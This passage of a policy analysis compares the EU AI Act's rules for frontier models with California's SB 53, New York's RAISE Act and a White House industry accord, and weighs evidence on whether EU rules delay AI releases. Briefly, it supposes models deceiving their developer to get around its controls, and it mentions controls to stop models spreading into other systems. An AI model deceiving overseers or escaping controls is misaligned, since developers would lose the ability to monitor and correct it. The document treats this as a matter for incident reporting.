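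European officials would also know less than American ones about models sold in Europe. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). American export controls may have caused part of that wait. The AI Office can now demand access for its own evaluations, but it would not use that power under a compromise that kept the rules only on paper.

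### Recognising American safeguards

A second compromise would resemble an adequacy decision, with the EU accepting that a lab following American rules had met its European duties. The AI Act has no procedure for this, but it lets a lab that does not follow the Code show compliance by other adequate means. The AI Office could therefore accept paperwork prepared under American rules as evidence, without a new law. The Commission has not announced any such plan. However, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Virkkunen argued in September 2026 that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws.

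The main candidates are two state laws: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have signed an accord with the White House. On 3 December 2026 they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

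| | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 and RAISE | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^25 operations, plus any the Commission designates | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Companies that signed |
| Evaluation | Required; the Code adds outside evaluators, with exceptions | Labs publish their methods and summaries of results; outside evaluators optional | Outside auditor to monitor model safety |
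| Mitigation | Required; the Commission can order more | Labs must follow the framework they wrote | Minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None among the December milestones |
| Cybersecurity | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | Labs describe how they secure unreleased weights | Controls to stop models entering other systems unexpectedly |
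| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeat violations | None |

The higher threshold in the state laws leaves out many models. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked about 18 models above the European threshold and three above the state one, according to CSIS. The real numbers are probably higher, since labs rarely publish their training compute and Epoch has to estimate it.

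Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hackers could therefore steal a lab's most dangerous model, and the lab would not have to tell California unless somebody was killed or injured or the theft led to a catastrophe.

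Under California's rules, the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have been reportable either. It might have been if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, because California also counts some deception of that kind as an incident. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured, but the dispute over the Act's exemption for testing would still arise.

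The state laws are stricter than the EU rules in some ways. They require large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions allowed, whereas the Code only requires developers to send theirs to the AI Office and sometimes publish a summary. The state laws also require large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. It is still unsettled whether the AI Act covers models that a company never releases.

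Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. Illinois has gone further and approved a law that requires outside evaluation. If the EU recognised SB 53 and RAISE in full, labs would still write frameworks and publish risk summaries, but Europe would lose the broader incident reports, most of the guarantee of outside evaluation, and the Commission's power to test a model and order changes.

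A narrower form of recognition would do less harm, and California's SB 53 already includes one. State officials may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if the federal rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and must withdraw that acceptance if the rules no longer meet that test. New York's new AI office can also approve federal standards for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The EU could apply the same test to one duty at a time and keep its own rules where the American ones fail it.

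Auditors could do some of the independent checking that SB 53 and RAISE leave optional. But the accord is nonbinding, as Semafor noted in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The December announcement did not specify what the auditors must test, how much access they will have or who will see their findings. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January. An auditor chosen by the lab could still help Europe if the AI Office insisted on reading the full report before relying on it.

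Recognition would also make European protection depend on American politics, as the data agreements did. The White House can abandon a voluntary accord at any time. The state laws are more secure, but CSIS reports that the Trump administration has created a task force to challenge state AI laws and has asked Congress to override those it considers cumbersome. New York's law also depends on officials to enforce it well. Private individuals cannot sue under it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

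### An international agreement

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They wanted qualified outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international body to set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Spain and Australia. The United States and China, where companies develop the most capable models, did not sign, nor did the UK, France, Japan or India.

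President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an agreement (Uuk, 2026). The EU renewed its efforts in November after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk cites, Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global AI governance with Congress, though she expected it to take time. Virkkunen was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, also wants to broker an agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

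The midterms may help less than EU officials hope, because the president conducts international negotiations and Trump's term lasts until January 2029. A Democratic Congress could pass stricter AI laws, which would make an agreement easier, but Trump could veto them.

A strong agreement would be the best of the three compromises for safety. A hacker can attack a European hospital using a model on a server anywhere in the world, and the AI Act does not apply to a lab that stays out of the European market. Shared incident reports would also help countries protect people from weaknesses found elsewhere.

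The risk is that the EU weakens its safety requirements to get an agreement. CSIS finds that nearly all existing frameworks share four measures, which it calls a "minimum common denominator": a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Outside evaluation is not among them. If the EU cut the Code back to those four measures in return for an American signature, it would lose roughly what it would lose by recognising the state laws. The Commission might also enforce the Act less strictly against American labs while talks continued, although Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing it.

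### Would strict enforcement keep AI out of Europe?

Companies and some politicians argue that strict rules would leave Europeans with later or weaker AI products. American firms have held products back before, and the best evidence on why is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

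Across both markets, the researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays or non-releases.

Individual cases fit this pattern. Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that Meta postponed upgrades to its Llama AI product in Europe in June 2024 because of the GDPR and scrutiny from the Irish regulator. When OpenAI brought a new ChatGPT feature to the EU late that year, press reports cited the AI Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. But that ban covers only workplaces and schools, and OpenAI announced the European release in October, before the ban applied.

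OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025. A commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed regulations in both places, but the AI Act cannot explain the delay in the UK, where it does not apply.

In a more recent example, Apple withheld its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU in June 2026 without giving a release date. Apple said that regulators had rejected every proposal it made for complying with the DMA, so the dispute concerned competition rather than AI safety (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

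On 12 June the US government caused another interruption by using export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew both until 1 July. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation. It found no case of a company delaying a publicly released model in the EU in the first five months of 2026.

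GovAI's data end two months before the Commission could enforce the model rules, so they do not prove that the AI Act is harmless. MLex reports that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later. Their comparison with the UK gives some reason for concern, because companies held back more models in the EU even though the two have similar data protection laws. This was probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI.

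Rules also appear to affect smaller European firms. In a 2025 survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of developers at small European tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, mostly on data handling and safety checks, while 60% had not. These firms build products, often on other companies' models, so the survey is weak evidence of whether Google or OpenAI would withhold a model.

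Article 55 gives a lab less reason to avoid Europe than the GDPR or the DMA, which can require a different product for European users. A test for bioweapons risk costs about the same whether or not the lab then sells the model in Europe, and a careful lab would run one anyway. The lab would gain from staying away mainly if the AI Office demanded something the lab refused to do elsewhere, such as handing over its weights. The Office could reduce that risk by explaining early what it expects and by testing sensitive models on the lab's own servers.

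*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argued that delaying the AI Act would damage the EU's credibility without giving European industry the capital, scale or technology to compete.

### Would labs apply European rules worldwide?

Supporters of strict enforcement hope for a "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for companies adopting EU standards outside Europe. The GDPR had such an effect on privacy policies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI companies still use the GDPR's terminology but that the AI Act has left only "faint traces" in their policies. Only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the Act, in a supplementary document. Privacy policies are weak evidence of safety practices, though, and the study predates enforcement.

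Safety measures should spread beyond the EU more easily than privacy rights. A company can show Europeans a different consent screen, but labs usually release much the same model everywhere. If the AI Office made a lab improve the security of its weights or repeat an inadequate test, Americans would benefit too.

It is harder to show that Europe caused the practices labs already have. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' safety frameworks closely match the Code, but it attributes the similarity to "coevolution". Many companies, researchers and campaigners influenced both the Code and the American state bills. Most of those bills took their compute threshold from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

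Labs would therefore probably keep their frameworks and many of their tests even if the EU stopped enforcing its rules. But without enforcement by the AI Office, practices that labs do not already follow voluntarily or under American law are unlikely to spread. These include giving outside evaluators deeper access and reporting a theft of model weights that injured nobody.
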